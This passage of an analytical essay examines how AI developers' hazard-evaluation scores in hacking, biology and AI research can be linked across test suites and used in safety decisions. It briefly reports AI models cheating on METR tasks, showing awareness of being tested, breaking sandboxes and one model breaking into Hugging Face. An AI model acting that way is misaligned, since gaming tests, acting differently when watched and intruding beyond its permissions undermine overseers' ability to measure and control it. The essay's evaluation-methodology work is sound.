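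The result also depends on how the organizer combines the experts' answers. If six experts put the chance of a successful attack at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, the median is 7.5% and the mean is almost 14%. A developer that published either figure alone would hide the twentyfold difference between the lowest and highest estimates.

Cyber experts can compare their estimates with records of real break-ins, but biosecurity experts have almost no comparable record because sophisticated biological attacks are extremely rare. A panel of biosecurity experts may agree closely and still be wrong, and with so few attacks to check against, the error might not be discovered.

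Murray and colleagues' method can also use AI models as simulated experts. This is cheap, but copies of one model are not independent judges, and a developer's model would be a poor choice to judge that developer's products.

### Who chooses the judges

B could change the first panel's verdict by rejecting two of its six judges. Without the two who said 70% and 75%, the median falls from 60% to 57.5%, which is below A's threshold. B might have reasonable grounds for objecting to them, such as past work for A. If B could instead commission several panels and publish only one result, it would choose the second panel's 55%.

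An outside body should therefore appoint the judges, choose the transcripts and publish every panel's result. Complete independence is hard to achieve, however, because few people understand both offensive hacking and AI models, and many of them work for or advise developers, or hope to. Johnson and Cohen also had trouble finding qualified examiners, for a much more ordinary task. A panel with no ties to the industry might also be less able to tell a dangerous transcript from a merely impressive one.

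Alternatively, the organizer could include some judges with ties to A and some with ties to B, and report their answers separately. Johnson and Cohen used more than one examiner from each board to check whether a board's examiners all leaned the same way. If A's judges matched 80% on Y to 70% on X and B's judges matched it to 50%, readers would learn more from the two numbers than from an average of 60%. The organizer would still need unaffiliated judges, because people from both companies may share an interest in high thresholds.

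Developers' existing policies provide little oversight of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve developers zero on involving internal auditors. A company that convened its own panel would usually choose the judges, supply the evidence and decide what to do with the answer.

### What B could report

B can say that a panel of six experts judged 80% on Y equal to 60% on X, with individual answers from 50% to 75%, and that a second panel judged it equal to 55%. B should publish the level descriptions, how the organizer chose the transcripts, who appointed the judges, and what ties the judges had to either company. It can't say that its model would score 60% or 55% on X, because the judges compared levels of work and didn't predict a test result. The panels also don't show that the model is below A's threshold, since half of the twelve judges placed it at or above the threshold.

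A could still adopt a panel's match as a rule, as athletics officials adopt a points table, but it would have to say in advance what happens when panels disagree. For example, it could require stronger safeguards whenever at least a third of all the judges placed a model at 60% or above. B's model would meet that condition with either panel.

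## What can be linked now in cyber, biology and AI research

A and B would need a panel only if nothing else connected their suites. Real developers sometimes have other links, because they run some of the same public benchmarks and because government institutes test several companies' models on the same tasks. How much this helps depends on the hazard.

### Hacking scores from three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software security flaws. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released a week later, scored 48.5%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 followed within days and solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39.2%, according to *Fable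 and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi's review of the model's system card (the developer's published report on a model's testing and safeguards).

The table adds some other reported hacking scores. The 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two sources for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, are less reliable. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* garbles some model names, and Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, took Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench from a security vendor.

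| Suite | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Mythos 5.2: 39.2% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5%; Astra: 42.4% | Carbon: 54.8% |
| ExploitBench | Mythos 5.2: close to the maximum | Astra: 100% | |
| SEC-bench Pro | | Astra: 85.4% | Carbon: 88.2% |
| CWE-bench | | Astra: 68% | Carbon: 71.0% |
| CVE Rediscovery | Mythos 5.2: 89.6% | | |
| RemoteExploitBench | | GPT-6 Cyber: 95% | |

Taken at face value, the ExploitGym row puts Google first and Anthropic last. Luck on individual tasks probably doesn't explain the order. The 6.3-point gap between Carbon and GPT-6 Cyber is about 2.6 times its standard error if the tasks are independent, and the gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 is larger.

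Differences in testing could explain it, though. One pass over 869 tasks can't give a score of 48.5%, because 421 successes make 48.4% and 422 make 48.6%. OpenAI must have used a different number of tasks or scored them in another way, such as averaging several runs. One pass over 869 tasks can't give the 42.4% for Astra either, for the same reason.

The number of tasks matters because, as thezvi notes, some of the 869 can't be solved. If Anthropic had left out 169 tasks as impossible, the same 341 successes would have given a score of 48.7%, level with GPT-6 Cyber. Developers do sometimes leave tasks out. *Section 3*, an online digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company ran only 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges because of infrastructure limits.

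Similar scores on different suites are even harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, and Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro. Both suites test finding flaws in software, but without a link between them, the close scores don't show that the two models are equally good at it. Anthropic built CVE Rediscovery from 1,829 flaws that were already public, some of which may have been in its models' training data.

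### Safeguards and model versions

Google says it ran Carbon's tests without guardrails. OpenAI's results on RemoteExploitBench show how much guardrails can affect scores. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, whereas Astra refused all of them under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for checking and fixing flaws. Astra's zero reflects OpenAI's safeguards and does not measure how well the model can hack.

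GPT-6 Cyber's 95% score is also imprecise. The model failed only one task, so the benchmark probably has just 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate would run from about 75% to nearly 100%.

Safeguards can mix the results of two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. When Fable blocks a hacking request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. An outsider who ran a hacking suite on Fable would therefore get some answers from Opus 4.8, and would need to know which ones in order to interpret the score.

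Evaluators sometimes test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Several evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker at hacking than the one Anthropic released in April 2026, so their results made the model look roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

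Comparisons within one company avoid many of these problems. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. If Anthropic tested both models under the same conditions, the result is good evidence of how they compare with each other. The result doesn't help a reader compare either model with Carbon.

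### One institute and one set of tasks

The UK AI Security Institute avoided most of these problems in its 2026 comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It used the same tasks for the open models and the leading closed ones, and found the open models 4 to 7 months behind.

The institute didn't need a link, because every model had a score on the same test. A and B could avoid needing one in the same way. If an institute ran X on B's new model, A would no longer need the 58% from regression, the 62.5% from linear equating or the 73% from the Rasch calculation.

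The figure in months still depends on the mix of tasks, as DeepSeek V4's lag did. A suite with more network intrusion or less code reading might give a different figure.

Common tasks are also useful only while models still fail some of them. ExploitBench separated Kimi K3, at 32%, from stronger models, but Mythos 5.2 and perhaps Astra are now at or near the top of its scale. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at how many flaws 21 organizations had found over time, and saw a steep rise when Mythos Preview came out. The rise is useful evidence of a real-world effect, but organizations probably search harder when they get a new tool, so it can't be turned into a score for the model.

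Hacking results can support calibration when one institute runs the tasks, as CAISI does for its cyber scale. Companies' self-reported scores support only a rough ranking, even on a shared benchmark, because the companies test under different conditions.

Companies could improve this with fairly little effort. If they published which ExploitGym tasks each model solved, and in how many attempts, analysts could compare the models on the same tasks and set aside the tasks that no model has solved. Each company could also run the same open-weight models in its own harness, without anyone sharing a secret model. If one open model scored 30% in Google's harness and 24% in OpenAI's, most of the gap between Carbon and GPT-6 Cyber would probably come from the harness. Several open models of different strengths would be better than one, since a harness can help some models far more than others.

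### Three versions of a virology test

Companies' biological tests are harder to compare because more of them are private and developers change the ones they share. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for clearer reporting, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards during testing and the scores of human experts. The standard applies only to reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test.

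In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. All three developers had used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests whether models can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and ProtocolQA, another set of questions about laboratory procedures.

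| | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Early question set, one answer to choose | Early question set, one answer to choose | All correct answers to choose |
| ProtocolQA | Rewritten with open-ended answers | Part of a larger set, LAB-Bench | Part of a larger set, LAB-Bench |
| Some other suites | Long-form biorisk questions, tacit knowledge | Proxy questions about weapons of mass destruction | Bioweapons knowledge, creative biology, long-form virology |
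| Criteria met, fully or partly | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, 8 of 22 for long-form biorisk | At most 5 of 19 for any suite | At most 11 of 23 for any suite |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, the three researchers settled disagreements together, and the companies could comment before publication. The exact counts still involve judgement, but there is little doubt about the size of the gaps in reporting.

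The format of the VCT made a large difference to scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

No conversion table could link these two formats for the two models, because it would have to turn 59% into both 44% and 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have become saturated, so it could no longer show o3's improvement. OpenAI's report named the format it used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Someone who read only the report would have had little reason to suspect that o3 had improved.

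Other gaps in the reports make it hard to choose a link. Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but left out the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three gave an example question from its tests or full details of how it got the best performance out of the model. Opus 4's report included a private test with 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Without an example, outsiders can't tell whether the questions cover textbook facts or the planning of an attack, or whether the test measures the same construct as anyone else's.

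Developers have good reason to withhold test questions that could help an attacker or end up in training data. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement in the report. The same body could judge whether two private tests are similar enough to link.

Reports have become longer since 2025, but not necessarily clearer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, threat modelling and outside testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that many scores in the report's 217 pages came with no way to tell what they meant, and that Google switched between older models so that Argon always won the comparison. This is one reader's opinion, but Google could easily answer the second complaint by using the same comparison models throughout.

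### Experts working with a model

Anthropic has moved partly towards tests that resemble real projects. For Mythos 5.2, experts worked with the model on tasks such as one involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage task, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the work without the model in the 16 hours allowed. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

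Publishing only the time saved would make Mythos 5.2 look much more dangerous than publishing only the feasibility scores. Only social moderation could link either figure to a VCT score.

For most biological results, that is the best link available between companies today. The VCT could support stronger links. If SecureBio ran its recommended format on every company's newest model, readers could compare the models directly on that one skill. If each company then ran a few older models on both the VCT and its private suite, an analyst could estimate projections between the two. The published results would have to include the correlations, because laboratory troubleshooting is only one part of making a weapon, and skill at it may be a poor predictor of skill at the other parts.

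### From a test score to help in the laboratory

Even perfectly linked biology scores would not show how much danger a given score represents. One way to find out is to test whether people do better in a real laboratory when they have access to a model. A randomized trial published in 2026 did this with 153 participants and AI models from mid-2025, and found that participants with AI did not do significantly better than those without it.

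The result contrasts with benchmark scores from the same period. When Reed and colleagues added human results to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model outperformed experts on three of the six biology and chemistry tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The VCT comparison favours the model, because its result came from an easier format than the experts' did. Still, models that rivalled experts on written questions did not measurably help people with lab work. People may fail because they handle cells badly or ask the model the wrong questions, and written tests measure neither.

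A finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't rule out uplift, and a trial of 153 people could easily miss an effect that matters for a weapon that might kill thousands. Suppose half of them had AI and 10% of those without it succeeded. The success rate with AI would have had to be about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If half of those without AI succeeded, the rate with AI would have had to be about 72%.

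The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so neither the trial's result nor a high biology score from a 2026 model is grounds for dismissing the other. To connect the two, researchers would have to repeat the trial with stronger models and record each model's scores on the same benchmarks. Four or five trials would provide few data points, but they would show whether uplift rises with the score and roughly what score it begins at, which linking written tests to each other can't show.

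### One model with three time horizons

For AI research and autonomy, METR comes closest to a common test, because it runs one suite on models from many companies. Even on one suite, though, results can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three 50% time horizons (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours), depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

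Suppose a model tries a task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if she leaves those runs out, and 70% if she counts them as successes. The choice of rule can therefore change the time horizon a lot when success declines slowly as tasks get longer.

METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest. METR measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and at that rate a factor of 24 equals about 20 months of progress. Two evaluators with the same tasks, model and even transcripts could therefore disagree by more than most of the gaps between companies.

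Counting cheating as failure shows how much honest work a user could get from the model. Excluding the cheating runs estimates what the model can do when it doesn't cheat, but the remaining runs may not be typical, because a model may cheat mainly on the tasks it can't solve. The most generous rule credits the model with work it didn't do. An evaluator could defend either of the first two rules if she used the same one for every model. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures would be doubtful whichever rule she chose.

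A model's awareness of being tested can disturb a comparison, as cheating can. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found signs of such awareness shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Those audits examine conduct, so the effect on hazard results may be small. But if awareness keeps rising with each generation, a link estimated on older models could fail for newer ones even if the tasks and the harness stayed the same.

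### Speed, share of work and research interns

The companies' own measures of AI research have less in common than their hacking scores. In September 2026 Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development reported the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern".

| Organization | What it measures | Result |
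|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of task a model completes half the time | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | How much faster AI progress has become | 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction | Yes, for tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days |

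The two Anthropic figures can't be converted into each other, even though they come from one company. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the pace would rise by a factor of only 1.35. To reach 1.88 that way, AI would have to take over about 47% of the work. AI may also speed up work that people lead, or the 26% may include work that was never holding up progress, and the share alone isn't enough to determine which is true.

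The factor of 1.88 is just below the doubling of pace that Anthropic's policy refers to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported in September that the company's measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. For Mythos 5.2, according to thezvi, 32 of 100 repeats of the calculation gave a factor of 2 or more, so the estimate is too uncertain to place the model below that level.

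METR estimated that research inside Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Its estimate refers to a newer internal model than the other figure does, so it can't simply be taken as independent confirmation. The two figures may also measure different things, since faster research inside one company doesn't translate directly into faster progress in its models' capabilities.

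Readers can also confuse the scales behind such estimates. Anthropic tracks its models' capabilities on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has almost the same name as Epoch's public version. The two scales are not linked, so their scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication to distinguish the two versions.

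The reported task durations don't establish that Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI, because the companies chose their own tasks and people may have given very different amounts of help. METR relayed Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. OpenAI's "intern" handles tasks of a few days, and Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

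METR's results allow direct comparisons between models with time horizons below about 16 hours, if METR treats cheating the same way for all of them. Only social moderation can link the companies' own measures now. A panel could decide how much acceleration a "research intern" implies, but the developers would first have to describe their tasks in much more detail.

METR needs more tasks that take weeks. It could also publish the outcome of every run and label those that involved cheating, so that others could decide how to count them. Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on one protocol for measuring acceleration, such as timing the same kinds of project with and without AI. They could also ask an outside body to write research questions that neither company has seen and run both companies' models on them. The questions would go out of date quickly, since each answer could become training data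 for the next model.

### A market basket of agreed tasks

Each of these improvements requires developers to agree on something. Mislevy discussed a more general agreement, on a "market basket" of tasks. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each month, even though no household buys exactly those goods. Similarly, schools or companies could keep their own tests but express their results as performance on one agreed collection of tasks.

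For hazard results, the main advantage of an agreed basket of tasks is that everyone could see what the numbers refer to. "Solves 58% of the agreed hacking tasks" is easier to understand than a position on a logit scale. The basket could also include very different kinds of tasks, as long as people agreed on their weights. Setting those weights would be a policy decision, like setting the points table in the decathlon.

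Developers may game a fixed basket, and in hacking they have reasons to aim for either a high or a low score. A high score can trigger safeguards, but it also helps sell the model to security teams. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised the model's cybersecurity as state of the art, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* called its model a major leap in security research. Some developers would therefore train their models to do well on the basket. In biology nobody advertises a high score on weapons tasks, so a developer that wanted to game the basket would more likely try to make its model do badly specifically on those tasks.

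Leaked tasks would inflate a model's score even if nobody meant to cheat. Suppose B's model can solve 58% of tasks like those in X, and the basket has 50 such tasks. If ten leaked into the training data and the model learned to solve all ten, its expected score would rise to about 66%, past A's threshold of 60%.

Varied tests are also better at finding dangers that nobody expected. If every developer ran only the agreed tasks, they would all miss the same things. A basket of exploit tasks, for example, would give little information about attacks on a whole company network, where Kimi K3 completed one attempt in ten. Anthropic learned about Mythos 5.2's poor judgement of novelty from experts who worked with it for hours, and a basket of short questions would probably have missed that.

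The best arrangement is probably a small basket of tasks used alongside the developers' own suites. An institute could keep the tasks secret, run them itself in one harness and replace a fifth of them each year. At each replacement, it would run several models on both the old and new versions of the basket to link them. OpenAI (2026) did part of this when it updated some of the alignment tests in Astra's system card and added Astra's results on the new versions. One model's results can't show whether the difficulty changed for models in general or only for that one, but results from several models on both versions could begin to show this.

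Even a modest basket would narrow the estimate for B's new model. Suppose A gave an institute 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool like X, and B's model solved 58. The 95% range for its success rate would be about 48% to 68%, compared with the 40% to 76% that regression gave for its score on X. That range still includes the 60% threshold. The institute would need about 375 tasks to get within 5 points either way, and even then it might not be able to tell whether a model this close to the threshold is above or below it.

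## Decisions that rest on comparing developers' results

A developer may skip some tests, relax a safeguard or keep training because of how its model compares with a competitor's. Companies and regulators make decisions like these with less evidence than a few hundred tasks from X would provide. Even that many tasks might not show whether B's new model is above or below A's threshold.

### Comparison with a model already judged safe

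The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a quick way to judge a new model, called a "relative capability assessment". The developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already studied. The new model passes if it is clearly weaker than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as the studied model and will have the same safeguards.

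A developer that runs both models on the same benchmarks in the same harness doesn't need a link between tests, but it still needs one from the benchmarks to the hazard. The Forum prefers benchmarks that correlate with broader capabilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about dangerous fields without testing everything in them. This inference is a projection, and it would have failed for GLM-5.2, which was better at hacking than its general capabilities suggested. The Forum allows for such cases, advising that a model with a new ability that could help with laboratory work may need thorough testing even if its general scores are below the frontier. Comparisons between companies are weaker still because, the Forum warns, developers run and score the same benchmarks differently.

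The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a rule based on this kind of comparison. The Code is voluntary, and providers of the most advanced models can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks, both general and risk-specific, must also all be "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.

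A provider with this status no longer has to bring in outside evaluators for that risk or give them free access to the model after release. If the status covers every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office.

The Code requires actual scores on the same benchmarks, so it needs no link between different ones, and a converted score would not satisfy it. This prevents a developer from choosing the conversion method that favors its model. Suppose A had a safe reference model that scored 59% on X. B could use regression to estimate its own model's score on X at 58% and claim that the model was weaker, even though rank matching would give an estimate of 62.5%, making it stronger. Under the Code, B would have to run the same benchmarks on both models.

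In practice, providers will mostly use their own models as references. A reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and the provider must have "sufficient visibility" into it. Under the Code, a provider is assumed to have this visibility into its own models and into any model whose parameters and other necessary details it has. B would rarely know that much about a closed model from A.

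A careless provider could use the margin of error to its advantage. Suppose the reference model solves 50 of 100 tasks and the new model solves 54. If the two results are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the provider could attribute the 4-point difference to chance. But the new model's real advantage could be as large as 18 points. The Code addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. Under a strict version of that requirement, the provider would show that even the top of the 95% range for the difference was no more than, say, 5 points. For two equal models that each solve half the tasks, this would take about 770 tasks.

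Small increases can also accumulate. The Code lets providers disregard minor gains in capability, and it does not expressly prevent them from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next. After five steps of 2 points each, the latest model would score 10 points higher than the original. Providers can avoid this by comparing every new model with the original reference.

Another exemption in the Code does compare developers. A provider need not meet the Code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The provider can make this comparison properly by running the open model in its own harness. But the exemption does not specify which benchmarks count or how to weigh them. The open model DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, so an analyst who chose only those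 four could call Opus 4.6 inferior. A safer rule would require the open model to be stronger in every capability that could lead to severe harm.

### Competitors' releases and a lead over them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company manages severe risks from its models. It accounts for competitors through "marginal risk", roughly the risk a release adds to what other models already make possible. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its safety requirements if other developers release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend to a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

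To use this provision, OpenAI has to establish that the other developer's model is about as dangerous as its own. If the model is public, OpenAI can run its own test suite on it, although the other developer's safeguards may lower the score. If only selected customers have access, OpenAI may have to rely on social moderation, judging from published results whether the model fits one of the levels OpenAI has described.

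Even when two models take the same test, the results may not show which is more capable. In ten attempts each, Mythos Preview completed six full network attacks and GPT-5.5 completed two. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six.

Showing that two models are equally capable would not be enough to determine the marginal risk. In the earlier example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and cause $5 million of harm with each success. If a rival's public model has already raised their success rate to 6%, an equally capable model does not raise it further. But if the new model is cheaper or easier to use and leads to 200 more attempts a year at that rate, it adds $60 million of expected harm a year.

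In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the document, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra had possibly reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November, so the provision on marginal risk probably still applied then.

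OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, acknowledges that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This makes marginal risk very hard to judge. OpenAI proposes basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and lower values are better.

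Companies could all measure perplexity on the same text, but their models may divide it into different tokens. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,300 tokens and has a perplexity of 6, while another splits it into 1,500 and has a perplexity of 5. The second model looks better but predicts the whole text slightly less well, because its errors add up over more tokens. Companies would have to correct for this, for example by measuring error per character. They would then have a common scale of general capability, but would still need a projection from that scale to hacking or biology capabilities.

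Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, makes a different comparison. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anterola and colleagues, who examined the same version in July, quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers.

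Measuring a lead requires calibration. The Epoch and CAISI scales can show a large lead in general capability but not a small one, and a competitor may have a better unreleased model. Someone also has to decide how many months make a lead significant.

Having more competitors also makes a developer more likely to underestimate its lead over the closest one. Suppose five rivals are all four months behind Anthropic, and each estimate of the gap has a standard error of two months. If the errors are independent, the rival that appears closest will seem 1.7 months behind on average. Anthropic could then conclude that it had no significant lead and keep going, when it was in fact four months ahead.

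In all four cases, a company that overestimates the other model is likely to test less, protect less or pause less than it should. It therefore has a reason to rate competitors and reference models highly. To guard against this, it could use the low end of the estimated range for the other model and the high end for its own.

### How the link changes A's decision

The table shows what A would decide about B's model under each link if A compared only the main result with its threshold of 60% on X.

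| Link | Result on X for 80% on Y | A's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equating, if X and Y were forms of one test | 62.5% | Crossed |
| Calibration, Rasch model | 73% | Crossed |
| Calibration, two-parameter model | 66% | Crossed |
| Statistical moderation, older reference models | 62.5% | Crossed |
| Statistical moderation, newer reference models | 55% | Not crossed |
| Social moderation, first panel | 60% | Crossed |
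| Social moderation, second panel | 55% | Not crossed |
| Projection | 58%, with a 95% range of 40% to 76% | 41% chance of crossing |

A can't decide by counting verdicts. Several of the results come from the same reference scores, so one unusual set of models could distort all of those results. The results also bear on different questions, and A's policy concerns the score that B's model would get on X. Only calibration and projection can predict that score for suites like these, and projection relies on fewer assumptions about how tasks work.

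Reporting only the 58% would produce another "not crossed" result and hide the 41% chance of reaching the threshold. The choice of link matters much less when a score is far from the threshold. If B's model had scored 30% on Y, linear matching with either group, the Rasch calculation and regression would all put it between 17% and 28% on X, and the projection would give it about a one in 5,000 chance of reaching 60%. The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers modest benchmark gains acceptable without deeper tests when a model is far from a threshold, but warns that small gains may matter when it is close.

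### Why a good link for groups can fail for one model

Suppose A wants to know how many models reach its threshold of 60% on X. It has Y scores for 1,000 models like the older reference models, and counts those that scored at least 77% on Y, which has the same rank as 60% on X. If the scores follow bell curves, A will count about 91 models, and about the same number would reach 60% on X.

The total is right, but only about 50 models are in both groups. Using A would put stronger safeguards on 41 models that would score below 60% on X and miss 41 that would reach it. The link is good enough to estimate how common models that would reach 60% are, because the two kinds of mistake cancel in the total, but a mistake about a particular model still affects its developer or anyone the model harms.

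A link can also estimate a trend well while getting every model's score wrong. If converted scores are always 3 points too low, the estimated rise from one year to the next is still correct, but the error is enough to put the prediction for B's model on the wrong side of A's threshold.

### The costs of a missed and a false crossing

A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards. A false crossing imposes them on a model that doesn't need them, which may delay a useful product or take experts away from more dangerous ones. If p is the chance that a model has reached the threshold, M the cost of a missed crossing and F the cost of a false one, A should apply the safeguards when:

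p > F / (F + M)

The table uses the projection to turn this rule into a score on Y.

| Cost of a missed crossing compared with a false one | Chance that justifies safeguards | Corresponding score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 83% |
| 3 times as high | 25% | 73% |
| 10 times as high | 9% | 63% |
| 100 times as high | 1% | 48% |

B's model scored 80%, so it would avoid the safeguards only if both mistakes were about equally bad, which is unlikely for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The Forum notes that developers may send too many models for further tests rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. In the bottom row, even an average reference model would need the safeguards, so the projection would no longer save A much work.

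A could also run X on the model, if B allowed it. A defines its threshold as a score on X, so the test would settle whether the policy applies. Suppose a false crossing causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed crossing causes a loss of 10. The expected loss is then 4.1 units if A does nothing and 0.59 if it applies the safeguards without a test. Testing is therefore the best choice if it causes a loss of less than 0.59 units, provided that the model isn't in use while A waits for the result.

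The same calculation gives a rough idea of how sure a company should be before it relaxes safeguards because of a competitor's model. If wrongly relaxing them is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping them, the company should be at least 91% sure that the comparison is right, and ten attempts at one simulated attack can't provide that much certainty.

### What to report with the comparison

The EU Code already requires providers to report how they ran and scored their tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. A provider that relies on a reference model must also justify its choice. These details would help an analyst check a comparison, but the provider may send the report to the AI Office privately. Anyone who publishes a claim that compares developers' results should state five things beside it. For B's model they would be:

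- Kind of link: a projection from Y to X by linear regression.
- Reference models: the name and version of every model used, with its harness and any safeguards that were active.
- Date: when each model took each suite, and when B will estimate the link again.
- Uncertainty: a predicted score of 58%, a 95% range of 40% to 76% and a 41% chance of reaching A's threshold.
- Sensitivity check: with the newer reference models and the same correlation of 0.8, a predicted score of 53% and a 17% chance of reaching the threshold.

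The sensitivity check changes the estimate a great deal but may not change the decision. If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false one, both 41% and 17% justify the safeguards. If it is only three times as bad, the 41% from the older reference models justifies them but the 17% from the newer ones doesn't, so A should ask B to run X.
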